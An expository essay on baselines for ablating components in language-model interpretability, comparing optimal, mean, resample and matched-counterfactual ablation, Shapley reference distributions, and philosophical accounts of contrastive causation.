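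Earlier researchers' hand-built circuits also looked better under optimal ablation. On the indirect object task, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-built one, and on Greater-Than it had 42% less. Under the other baselines, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss on the first task and 70–84% less on the second. Li and Janson argue that the hand-built circuits probably do contain the important components, so an ablation method that gives them such high loss must itself be adding damage. This is reasonable evidence, particularly as Wang and colleagues developed the indirect object circuit using mean ablation, which should have favoured the mean. The argument assumes, however, that the hand-built circuits are nearly right.

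The constant can also change conclusions about location. Li and Janson repeated the noise experiments on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's embeddings with a learned constant before restoring activations. With noise, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at every subject token recovered 33.8% of the lost probability, and restoring them at the last subject token alone recovered 19.3%. With the constant, the figures were 35.2% and 11.1%. The earlier subject tokens therefore seem to matter more than they appeared to with noise.

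### A test on a newer model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with three baselines. They scored each method by how far its circuits' behaviour departed from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. When scoring a circuit, they replaced the activations of excluded connections with matched counterfactuals, whichever baseline they had used to find it.

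| Model and task | Mean | Optimal | Matched counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Matched counterfactuals did best because their search used the same baseline as the scoring, as the benchmark's developers had expected. The advantage disappeared in a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit, which let them check directly whether each method picked out the right connections. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the mean scored 0.78, the optimal constant 0.77 and the matched counterfactual 0.73.

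The comparison is a limited test of Li and Janson's method. To save computation, the benchmark's developers learned the constants before searching for the circuit, instead of learning both together. Optimal ablation also took too long to run on the larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, so the benchmark has no results for it on either. The evidence beyond GPT-2 comes from a single model with half a billion parameters.

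### Unique for one task and one loss

The optimal gap is unique only once the researcher has fixed the task's inputs and the loss. Suppose a component passes on a single bit and the model outputs that bit. Under squared loss, the best constant is the bit's mean and the gap is its variance. If the bit is 1 on 90% of the inputs, the constant is 0.9 and the gap is 0.09. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the constant is 0.5 and the gap is 0.25. The table adds two other losses. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the output is the probability of one of two answers.

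| Loss | Constant, 90% ones | Gap | Constant, 50% ones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Absolute difference | 1 | 0.1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The component does the same thing in both cases, and only the mix of inputs differs. Li and Janson would accept this result, because they define importance relative to a task. But then the researcher's choice of prompts determines whether the measured importance is 0.09 or 0.25.

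Changing the loss can reverse a ranking of components. Suppose one component contributes 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, while another contributes −0.5 or 0.5 equally often. With a linear readout, their optimal gaps are 0.99 and 0.25 under squared loss, but 0.1 and 0.5 under absolute loss. Asking how well the model could have done doesn't determine which loss to use, because it doesn't specify whether one large error is worse than many small ones.

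The best constant for a component also depends on what else the researcher ablates. Suppose two components always carry the same value, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model outputs their product, which is always 1. If the researcher replaces only one of them with a constant c, the output becomes c or −c. The average squared change is c² + 1, so the best constant is 0 and the gap is 1. If the researcher replaces both with 1, the gap is 0. A researcher therefore can't find a component's optimal constant once and reuse it for every ablation. This is why Li and Janson couldn't use optimal ablation with ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time and would need new constants for every candidate circuit.

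### Constants that supply the usual answer

When the bit is 1 on 90% of the inputs, the constant 0.9 gives later layers no information about the current input, but it still reflects which answer is more common. If the model answered "yes" whenever the value was above 0.5, it would now always answer "yes", which matches its original answer on 90% of the inputs. If every prompt in the task called for "yes", the gap would be 0, even though the model was copying the bit each time.

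Averages and resampled activations can also carry a task's usual answer. But optimal ablation trains its constants on the outputs, so in a keep-only test, which replaces nearly every component with a trained constant, the constants might together produce the behaviour even if the circuit doesn't.

Li and Janson checked for this by training constants for random circuits too. On the indirect object task, random circuits with 400–500 connections had an average loss of 2.723, compared with 0.176 for a circuit their search found. On Greater-Than, the losses were 0.900 and 0.029. The constants couldn't make an arbitrary circuit do either task. Li and Janson trained these constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, but a smaller check suggested that more training would have helped the random circuits only a little.

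On the indirect object task, random circuits lost 40% less with trained constants than with means. Some of that improvement may come from reduced spoofing and some from general help with the task, such as a signal that a name comes next, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

A component that outputs only 0 or 1 never produces 0.9. Almost any replacement creates a combination of activations that no input would, so Li and Janson object to an unfamiliar value only if it gives later layers false information.

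### Doing without a component

Li and Janson acknowledge that a trained constant may also bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't ordinarily use for the task. They doubt that a model has many of these, because duplicate mechanisms waste capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a reason to take the possibility more seriously.

In the three-module example, M2's optimal gap is only 0.01 because its best constant switches on the backup. This is the right answer to Li and Janson's question, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether the model ordinarily relies on M2.

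If swapping a component's activations between inputs never changes the output, any one of those activations is a harmless constant, so the optimal gap must be 0. The converse doesn't hold. If the backup were perfect, M2's optimal gap would be 0, but its resample score would still be 2.

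## The alternative the questioner has in mind

Optimal ablation measures the best a model could do without a component. People often want to know something else, such as why a model gave one answer rather than another. On one view, the right baseline for such a question is the alternative the questioner has in mind.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue for this view for input features, such as the income and debts on a loan application. Most methods treat the reference distribution as a technical setting. Merrick and Taly want the person receiving the explanation to choose it consciously, because it determines what the explanation contrasts the prediction with. For example, a student who asks why grading software gave an essay a B+ probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−. The references should then be the essays that got an A−, rather than all the essays.

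### Refused rather than what?

Merrick and Taly use Shapley values, which credit each input feature with a share of a prediction. The calculation starts with a reference applicant's features and swaps in the actual applicant's one at a time, recording how much each swap changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of swapping. The values add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores, so they explain that difference rather than the score itself. With many references, each feature's value is the average over all of them.

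Suppose a lender's score is an applicant's income, in thousands of dollars, minus 5 for each recently opened account. The lender accepts applicants who score 30 or more. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and five new accounts scores 15, so the lender refuses the loan. Because the score is a weighted sum, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average.

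| References | Average income | Average new accounts | Average score | Credit to income | Credit to accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35 | 3 | 20 | +5 | −10 |
| Accepted applicants | 55 | 2 | 45 | −15 | −15 |
| Accepted applicants with similar incomes | 45 | 2 | 35 | −5 | −15 |

The first row answers "Why did I get 15 rather than the average score?", and there income counts in the applicant's favour. The second answers "Why did the lender refuse me rather than accept me?", and there income counts against the applicant. Both rows are correct, because this applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average accepted one. But the first row doesn't explain the refusal, since the lender would also turn down someone with the average score of 20. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian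 and colleagues, 2020) adds that there may be no possible case with the average score, so it can be odd to expect that score.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the same reversal. One feature seems to protect an applicant from rejection when the applicant is compared with the whole training set, but counts towards rejection when the comparison is with similar applicants whom the model accepted. Albini and colleagues prefer to use similar applicants because someone with new accounts and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with long-standing homeowners.

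The effect was milder in Merrick and Taly's own test, which used real loan data and a model that predicts default. They explained why one high-income borrower had a risk score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, whose scores averaged 0.14, they attributed 0.10 of the difference to recently opened accounts and 0.00 each to income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants, whose scores averaged 0.05, they attributed 0.11 to the accounts and 0.02 to 0.03 to each of the other three features. No sign changed and the accounts still mattered most, but three features that had seemed irrelevant now had some influence.

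The table's third row shows that "rather than accepted" still leaves a choice of references. Similarly, Watson (2022) argues in *Rational Shapley Values* that even after the questioner has settled on an alternative outcome, someone must decide whether the swapped features vary independently of the others or stay correlated with them as in the data. Watson thinks neither option is better in general and that each answers a different question.

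### Matched pairs of prompts

For components, the questioner's alternative is a matched counterfactual. To explain why a model continues "The manager" with "is" rather than "are", a researcher replaces a component's activation with its activation on "The managers", which isolates grammatical number. Using the activation from "The teacher" would isolate the occupation instead.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the choice of prompt pair changes what patching tests. Patching in an activation from "The Louvre is in" tests whether a component carries information about the landmark. Patching in one from "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests whether it carries information about the prompt's language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" tests whether it helps select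 which fact about the landmark to recall. Zeroing a component could disrupt the output if it carried any of this information, and the result wouldn't show which kind.

*MIB*, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, supplies these pairs in advance. Each prompt in its indirect object task comes with eight altered versions. The table shows four of them for a prompt in which Nick and John visit a car dealership, Nick offers someone a nail, and the model must name the recipient.

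| First two names | Third name | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Nick | Nick | John | the order of the names |
| Nick, John | John | Nick | which name occurs twice |
| Max, Fred | Max | Fred | the names themselves |
| Nick, John | Bob | none | whether any name occurs twice |

The benchmark scores circuits using the version with Bob. The models process text from left to right, so every activation before the third name is identical in the two prompts. A circuit can therefore leave out the model's processing of the first clause without lowering its score. If the altered prompt used three new names, as Wang and colleagues' did, some of that processing would affect the score. Mueller and colleagues recognise that the altered prompt largely defines the task, so they insist that everyone use the same one.

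Fixed pairs make scores comparable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams tested eight circuit-finding methods on the benchmark. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the best entry's circuits departed from the full model's behaviour by 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the best earlier method. Because both methods were tested on the same altered prompts, a difference in the pairs can't explain the gap. But the scores are comparable because the methods share a convention, which gives no reason to think that Bob is a better alternative than Fred.

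### When there is no good pair

Good pairs are hard to write, and some prompts have no obvious partner. The benchmark includes four-option school science questions such as "How does a tiger get stripes?" These questions don't share a template, so Mueller and colleagues altered only the order of the options and the symbols that label them. The resulting pairs can reveal components that track the right option's position or label, but they are poorly suited to finding components that supply knowledge about tigers, because both prompts require the same knowledge.

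The alternative is even harder to identify in open-ended tasks. If a model writes a story or a long proof, it is unclear what a minimally different prompt would be, or which continuation would count as the alternative. Mueller suggests that when there is no clear wrong answer, a researcher can measure only the right answer's score and take the replacement from an unrelated input or an average over general text. This experiment is workable, but its baseline no longer comes from the questioner's alternative.

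Sometimes a variable can't change by itself. The benchmark pairs 27 + 64, which requires carrying a one, with 21 + 60, which doesn't. The last digits must differ too, because they determine whether a one is carried. A researcher could add a second pair, 27 + 64 and 28 + 64, in which a last digit changes but both sums still carry a one. A component that responds to the change in the first pair but not the second is a reasonable candidate for carrying the one.

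### What a pair leaves out

Matched pairs can't detect a mechanism that works the same way in both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that recognise a political leader or make the answer a country.

A defender of matched pairs can reply that this is what the questioner asked for. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "Germany" rather than "America" already assumes that the answer is a country. The reply is fair as long as the researcher's conclusion is equally narrow, but it doesn't support a claim to have found everything the model uses to name Merkel's country.

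The usual remedy is to test several alternatives. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If the altered prompt replaces "Nobel" with a random word, swapping in the head's activation from that prompt disrupts the answer. If it replaces only "Peace", the head still copies "Nobel" and the swap has no effect. Together, the two results show that the head depends on "Nobel" rather than "Peace". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how language models count letters in a word, and similarly uses prompts that change the word, the letter to be counted, or both.

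Testing more prompt pairs gives a fuller picture but never a complete one, because the results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to find out what a component tracks. To check a whole circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

### When the questioner picks the wrong alternative

The questioner may also be wrong about which alternatives the model was likely to produce. In the indirect object task, researchers usually ask why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" rather than "John". The model nearly always scores the right name above the other one, but when Mueller and colleagues let it choose any token, its accuracy on their version of the task was 92%. Many of its wrong answers are therefore probably neither name, and comparing "Mary" with "John" does little to explain them.

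A question can also presuppose a variable that the model doesn't use. To test whether models carry the one when adding, Mueller and colleagues transplanted that information from one sum to another. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one and 30 + 47 doesn't, so a model that carries should answer 32 instead of 42 to the first sum when given the second sum's "nothing to carry". Their method searched the residual stream for the directions that best fit the hypothesis. At the best layer, the answer matched the prediction 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% of the time in Gemma-2 2B. For a similar hypothesis about the position of the right option in the science questions, the figures were 84% and 88%. The models may not add by carrying, or the search may have missed the right directions. Either way, the fact that people understand addition in terms of carrying is weak evidence that a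 model distinguishes "carried" from "not carried".

As a partial solution, Merrick and Taly propose computing the explanation against many single references and then grouping the references that give similar results. They applied this to a model that estimates the probability that an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The model produced a surprisingly low estimate for one highly educated person. The table shows how much three of the features raised or lowered that estimate.

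| References | Share of references | Average estimate | Capital gains | Education | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | +0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 |

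Education seems irrelevant on average only because it helps this person compared with group 4 and hurts compared with group 5. A questioner who had chosen all adults as the alternative would have missed this. The method still needs a sensible initial pool of references. When Merrick and Taly drew each feature uniformly from its range, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, nearly all the credit. More than 90% of the people in the data, including this one, had no capital gains, but almost every artificial reference had some.

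### From an alternative input to an activation

An alternative answer doesn't determine a single replacement activation. "The managers", "The teachers" and "The manager and the clerk" would all call for "are". If a component contributes 3 on "The manager", −1 on "The managers" and −2 on "The teachers", replacing its activation with the one from "The managers" shifts the output by 4, while using the one from "The teachers" shifts it by 5. A researcher could also use the average over many plural sentences. "The managers" is the natural choice because it changes the prompt least, but "rather than 'are'" doesn't specify the smallest change.

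Even after fixing the pair of prompts, an experimenter must choose which one supplies the activation and which receives it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, here called P and R, that feed a third. Suppose the third component is active only if P and R both are. The original prompt activates both, and the altered prompt activates neither. Putting P's altered activation into the original run switches the third component off, so P seems important. Putting P's original activation into the altered run changes nothing, because R is still inactive. If either P or R were enough to activate the third component, the first intervention would change nothing and the second would switch the third component on.

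The first procedure tests whether P's activation is needed to keep the model's answer, and the second tests whether that activation is enough to restore it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, uses the second procedure, putting activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". It concludes that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information must be elsewhere, but that doesn't follow, since P carries relevant information that has no effect without R. Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends testing in both directions, which also helps find components that perform the same function.

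### The question asked and the component's role

The loan example supports the claim that the questioner's contrast at least partly determines the question. Saying that the contrast reveals what a feature or component really does in the model is a further claim.

An example from Watson shows why the two claims are different. Two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical measurements, and a model gives both the same poor prognosis for diabetes. Bert would accept a low-fat diet but not a low-carbohydrate one, and Ernie the reverse, so Watson compares each with a different group of patients. Body mass index scores 94.9 for Bert and 42.6 for Ernie, while blood pressure scores 29.2 and 66.9, so the two features swap order. The model performed the same computation for both men, so the difference between their explanations can't reflect a difference in what the model did, although each explanation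 may be more useful to the man who receives it.

Some results don't depend on the questioner's choice. Merrick and Taly prove that if changing a feature never affects the output, its Shapley value is zero whatever reference distribution the questioner chooses. The proof requires the swapped features to vary independently of the features that stay fixed. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that considers only whether an applicant is male, in a population where all the good lifters are men. A method that keeps the features correlated gives gender and lifting ability equal credit, because being a good lifter reveals that an applicant is a man. Equal credit may answer a question about the population, but it is wrong about the model, which doesn't use lifting ability.

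A matched pair likewise shows how much the model's output changes when one activation replaces another. The risk is treating this fact about the model as a description of the component. A component that responds to "The managers" might respond just as strongly to "The table", because it carries both number and whether the noun refers to a person. Calling it a number component would then reflect the researcher's choice of pair.

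A pair of inputs can provide better evidence about a component's role when competing descriptions of that role predict different outputs. In one of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, the options are labelled A to D and the right answer is D. The altered version labels them E, Z, F and L and moves the right option to third place, so the right answer is F. A researcher transplants a component's activation from the altered version into the original. If the component carries the position of the right option, the model should output C, the third label in the original. If it carries the label itself, the model should output F. Although the researcher chose the contrast, the output can still show that their description of the component is wrong.

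## The pluralist view that every causal claim needs a contrast

Pluralists about baselines think a causal claim about a component can only compare one activation with another, such as the two produced by a matched pair of prompts. They consider "this head matters" incomplete until someone specifies an alternative activation. The idea comes from a philosophical debate about causation in general.

### Causes and their alternatives

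Jonathan Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* describes a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" takes the passengers slowly to the station, and "express" takes them there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive. Setting it to local rather than express did not, because they would have arrived anyway, but it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. There was only one setting and one arrival, so what the setting caused must depend on the alternatives.

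Schaffer takes the example from Hitchcock (1996), who argues in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* that one account can cover contrasts in both causal claims and explanations. Hitchcock works within a theory on which causes change the probabilities of their effects. Such a theory needs alternatives because smoking ten cigarettes a day raises the risk of lung cancer compared with smoking none, but lowers it compared with smoking forty.

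The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists several versions of the view. One adds an alternative only to the effect, and another, based on Hitchcock's work, adds one only to the cause. Schaffer's 2005 paper "Contrastive Causation" adds both, so a causal claim has four places: c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. Roughly, the claim is true if e* would have happened had c* happened.

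James Woodward reaches a similar conclusion in *Making Things Happen* (2003) by considering what it takes to manipulate a cause. In a passage that Schaffer quotes, Woodward points out that changing a cause means moving it from one state to a specific other state, and that what happens to the effect depends on the new state. Ablation is a manipulation of this kind.

Another of Schaffer's examples resembles the dispute over whether to use zero or the mean as the baseline. Forest rangers would blame a fire on lightning and deny that oxygen caused it, because they take oxygen for granted. Visitors from Venus might blame the oxygen, because they see an atmosphere without it as a real possibility. The constant part of a head's output is like the oxygen, because it is there on every input. Zero ablation compares the head with one that lacks this constant, while mean ablation compares it with one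 that still has it.

### The claim in full

For a component of a neural network, the four-place claim is: on input x, the component's having value a rather than a* makes the output o rather than o*. It is true if a is the component's ordinary activation on x, and

M_A(x, a) = o, M_A(x, a*) = o*, and o ≠ o*.

On an example input, component A contributes 11 and the other components contribute nothing. The table gives the output for A's actual value and three alternatives, with both the linear readout and the squared readout, (a − 10)².

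| Value of A | Linear output | Squared output |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (actual) | 11 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

With the linear readout, A's being 11 rather than 9 makes the output 11 rather than 9. With the squared readout, A's being 11 rather than 9 makes no difference, but its being 11 rather than 10 makes the output 1 rather than 0. Someone who says that A matters to the squared output and someone who says that it doesn't may both be right, if the first is comparing 11 with 10 and the second is comparing 11 with 9.

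A causal claim can also depend on the alternative output. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) gives the example that Adam ate the apple because he was hungry. This may be true if the alternative was giving the apple back to Eve, and false if the alternative was eating a pear. Similarly, suppose a head in GPT-2 adds 2 to the scores of both "Mary" and "John" and nothing to any other word. Compared with adding nothing to any score, the head helps make the output a name rather than a pronoun, but it doesn't help make it "Mary" rather than "John". A researcher who measures only the difference between the two names' scores will find no effect.

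Leaving out the alternatives can also create false chains of causes. *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (Montminy and Russo, 2015) discusses an example in which a dog bites off a terrorist's right forefinger, so the terrorist detonates a bomb with the left one. The bite caused the left-handed press, and the left-handed press caused the explosion, but the bite didn't cause the explosion. According to Schaffer, the alternative to the left-handed press changes between the first two claims. The bite made the terrorist press with the left finger rather than the right, while the explosion happened because the terrorist pressed with the left finger rather than walking away.

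Mueller warns that causal chains in neural networks often fail in the same way, as component A illustrates. Suppose an earlier component makes A contribute 11 rather than 9. With the squared readout, the output changes if A contributes 11 rather than 10, but not if it contributes 11 rather than 9. The earlier component only ever moves A between 9 and 11, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it changes the output. A researcher who traces a circuit one link at a time can make this mistake by using a different baseline for each link.

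### What the network determines without a baseline

The best argument for pluralism rests on how the network responds to interventions, not on how people talk about causes. For any input, the network determines the output that would follow from each possible activation of A. This mapping from activations to outputs has no baseline, because it includes the result of every replacement anyone could choose. Reducing it to a single score requires deciding how much weight to give each replacement.

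For component A, the average squared change in the output when a constant a replaces its activation is

- 1 + (a − 10)² with the linear readout, and
- ((a − 10)² − 1)² with the squared readout.

Each baseline evaluates the same two formulas at different points.

| Baseline | Replacements that get weight | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 | 9,801 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 9 and 11, equally | 2 | 0 |
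| Optimal | any value that does the least damage | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who knows the formulas can calculate every score in the table. So two researchers who report 101 and 1 for the same component have summarised the same facts with different weights, and don't disagree about the network.

This is a strong argument, because it assumes only that the network computes a fixed function. But the response still depends on some choices. It depends on where the researcher draws the component's boundary, since moving a constant of 10 downstream shifts the whole curve by 10. It also depends on the state of the other components. In the three-module example from *Causal scrubbing*, the response to the backup M3 is flat while M2 is working but not when M2 is off.

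Researchers also cannot avoid the problem by reporting the model's response to every possible value of a component. An attention head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers at each position, and testing every combination of ten values per number would take 10⁶⁴ runs for one position in one input. They therefore have to summarise the response, which requires deciding how much weight to give each alternative value.

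### Moderate and strong pluralism

The fact that a summary needs weights doesn't make every choice of weights equally good. Suppose a car travels 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 45 km/h if each kilometre counts equally and 40 km/h if each minute counts equally. Both averages depend on a choice of weights, but someone who wants to know how long the journey took needs the second, since 120 km at 40 km/h takes three hours, the actual journey time.

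Moderate pluralism is the view that no baseline suits every question, but each clear question has at least one suitable baseline. Strong pluralism is the view that no baseline is better than any other, even for a stated question.

The response-function argument supports only the moderate version of pluralism. The squared output doesn't depend on whether A contributes 9 or 11, so if that is the question, resample ablation's score of 0 is correct and mean ablation's score of 1 is misleading. The mean is a worse baseline for this question, which is enough to refute strong pluralism. A strong pluralist could reply that the choice of question is itself a convention. But people also choose whether to measure a table's height or its width, and once they have chosen, some answers are still better than others.

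In *Contrastive Causation in the Law* (2011), Schaffer argues that legal reasoning already relies on contrasts. To decide whether a defendant's breach of duty caused some damage, a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted lawfully. Suppose a speeding driver injures a pedestrian who would have suffered the same injury even if the driver had kept to the speed limit. The speeding didn't cause the injury. Staying at home would have prevented it, and is a meaningful contrast, but it doesn't help to answer the court's question.

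Pluralism of this kind doesn't make causation subjective. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, questions the assumption that there is always an objective fact about whether two events stand in *the* causal relation. One can share that doubt and still think it is an objective fact that setting the switch to local rather than broken prevented a derailment. Contrastive claims are easier to check in a network than on a railway, because a researcher can rerun the same input with the alternative activation in place.

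Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend a similar approach to interpretability research, in which researchers state the exact quantity that would answer their question and the kinds of intervention that define it. On their account, if ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, this supports a claim about the effect of the chosen ablation, but doesn't show that the behaviour could be located only in that circuit. They compare this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so finding the real difference between them requires the right test, a magnet.

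### Does anything go?

Critics object that too many things count as causes under pluralism. Montminy and Russo repeat another philosopher's example, in which Susan scratches her nose and is later arrested for something unrelated. If she had vaporised instead, nobody could have arrested her. Schaffer's account therefore seems to imply that scratching her nose rather than vaporising caused her arrest.

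Networks provide many such cases, because almost any component can look enormously important if the alternative is extreme enough. With the squared readout, for example, the output is 1 rather than 980,100 because A contributes 11 rather than 1,000.

A pluralist can accept the claim about 1,000, because it is true and readers can see from the stated contrast how little it means. Dropping the contrast and reporting only that A is very important would mislead them. This reply works for a four-place claim, but it doesn't help decide which alternatives are worth testing. To decide that, a moderate pluralist has to consider the question being asked. If someone asks how A's variation between inputs affects the output, 1,000 is a bad choice because A never takes that value.

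Montminy and Russo would rule out far-fetched alternatives by counting only "relevant alterations" of a cause, and they think relevance doesn't depend on who is speaking. An alteration is relevant if it would remove the event completely, if it lies somewhere between the event and its removal, or if some norm calls for it. The norm can be statistical, functional, social, moral or prudential. A gardener's failure to water some flowers can cause them to wilt because watering them is the gardener's job, but the Queen of England's failure doesn't count because no norm requires her to water them.

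This approach explains what is wrong with 1,000, which is neither between 11 and 0 nor normal for A. But it doesn't settle the choice of baseline. Removing poison from a cup of coffee clearly means leaving no poison in it. Removing A could mean setting its contribution to 0, but after the constant of 10 has moved downstream, the same procedure leaves later layers with a total of 10. Montminy and Russo would need to specify what removing a component means, and the dispute over zero ablation is largely about that question.

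### Effects that need no named alternative

Montminy and Russo also argue that some causal claims are true whatever alternatives people have in mind. Suppose an assassin considers putting 10 mg of poison in someone's coffee but puts in 5 mg instead, and either dose would have been fatal. If the only alternative under discussion is 10 mg, Schaffer's account implies that one could truthfully deny that the 5 mg caused the death, a denial hardly anyone would accept.

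Their own account avoids this result by counting c as a cause of e, roughly, if at least one relevant alteration of c would have led to a significantly different outcome. Leaving out the poison would have saved the victim, so the poison was a cause, regardless of what anyone was discussing. Woodward similarly defines X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed, as Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

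Pluralists should concede that "Component A affects the output" can be true without anyone naming an alternative, because it can mean that some alternative would change the output. With the linear readout, every alternative would. But whether the claim is true still depends on which alternatives are allowed. With the squared readout, the claim is false if A can only be 9 or 11 and true if A can also be 10.

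A contrastive causal claim doesn't measure a component's importance, even when everyone agrees on the alternatives. Nearly every component in a real network affects the output under some replacement. Montminy and Russo require a significant difference so that a distant planet whose gravity slightly alters a thrown rock's path doesn't count as a cause of the bottle shattering. Researchers need a similar threshold for components, and whether an effect exceeds it depends on the replacement. With the linear readout, replacing 11 with 10 gives a squared change of 1, while replacing it with 0 gives 121.

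### Speaking without a contrast in mind

Researchers often say, without thinking of any alternative, that a head copies names or detects repetition. Schaffer argues that context supplies the alternative, much as it determines who "I" refers to. He also argues that a claim with the wrong contrast sounds false and not merely irrelevant. An example is the claim that setting the switch to local rather than express caused the passengers to arrive.

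Montminy and Russo reply that Schaffer's railway example changes the facts as well as the conversation. If the switch was on broken before someone moved it to local, then the move made a difference, whatever the speakers expected. They also use against him his own example of a king who eats soup and dies, where people ask whether the two events are connected. Nobody is considering what else the king might have eaten, so it is unclear where the alternative would come from. Schaffer admits he doesn't know how to solve this problem.

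The objections are serious for a theory of what the word "cause" means, but they matter much less for ablation. An experimenter can't leave the alternative open, as an ordinary speaker can, because ablation requires choosing an activation to replace the component's own. The objection about changing facts also fails against the explicit claims about the switch, since "local rather than broken" and "local rather than express" have different effects on whether the passengers arrive even when the facts stay the same.

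Some descriptions of heads don't need a baseline. "This head copies names" may describe only how the head's output varies with its input, which a researcher can check by running the model on many prompts and recording the head's activation without replacing it. The description becomes a claim about the head's contribution to the model's answer only when someone adds that the model relies on the copied name, and testing that requires replacing the activation.

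The philosopher Gijsbers suggests that contrastive and non-contrastive views of explanation can be reconciled once we understand how the two kinds of explanation are related. For a network, the relation is fairly simple. The whole response doesn't involve a contrast, and each contrastive claim compares two points on it.

### Default states

Another proposal is that every system has a default state, which serves as the alternative when nobody names one. In a simple version that Schaffer describes, c causes e if the default for e would have occurred had the default for c occurred. The proposal fits sparse features well, since most of them are off on most inputs.

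But a default is one way of choosing a contrast, so the proposal doesn't show that causal claims can do without contrasts. As Schaffer points out, theories based on defaults usually start with a range of possible values for each variable and then mark some of them as normal.

The proposal also works badly for components like A. If "default" means statistically normal, both 9 and 11 qualify because they are equally common. A is then already in a default state on every ordinary input, so returning it to its default would change nothing. With the linear readout, this would imply that A never affects the output, although the output follows A exactly. A's behaviour also gives no reason to choose 9 rather than 11 as the only default.

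A functional default would avoid this problem if we could specify what a component does when it isn't performing its function. That may be possible for an attention head that attends to an uninformative token unless a particular pattern appears. But for many components, nobody knows enough about their function to identify such a state before running the experiments that need the baseline.

### Rankings that hold under every baseline

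Researchers often care more about which components matter most than about exact scores. If the scores of two components can rise without limit, no ranking of them can hold for every baseline, because an extreme enough replacement could put either one first. But a ranking can hold for every baseline in a limited range.

Li and Janson's proof shows that any total ablation gives a weighted average of the scores for the constants it uses, so a researcher can find the highest and lowest possible scores by checking only the constants. Suppose the researcher replaces each component's contribution only with values between the lowest and highest it ordinarily takes. With a linear readout, the possible scores for components A and B are as follows.

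| Component | Permitted values | Average squared change | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9 or 11) | 9 to 11 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| B (−2 or 2) | −2 to 2 | 4 to 8 | 2 |

B's lowest score is higher than A's highest under either measure, so B ranks above A for any constant or mixture of constants in these ranges, even if the researcher uses a different kind of baseline for each component. B is no longer guaranteed to rank higher if A's replacement can lie more than about 1.7 from its mean of 10, as zero does by a wide margin, because A's average squared change can then exceed 4.

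The guarantee also doesn't cover matched counterfactuals, since pairs that always flip A's value and never change B's would put A first.

A weaker condition is enough if the researcher uses the same method for both components. With a linear readout and squared loss, one component ranks above another under zero, mean and resample ablation if its variance σ² and its σ² + μ² are both larger. B has a larger variance than A but a smaller σ² + μ², so zero ablation reverses their order.

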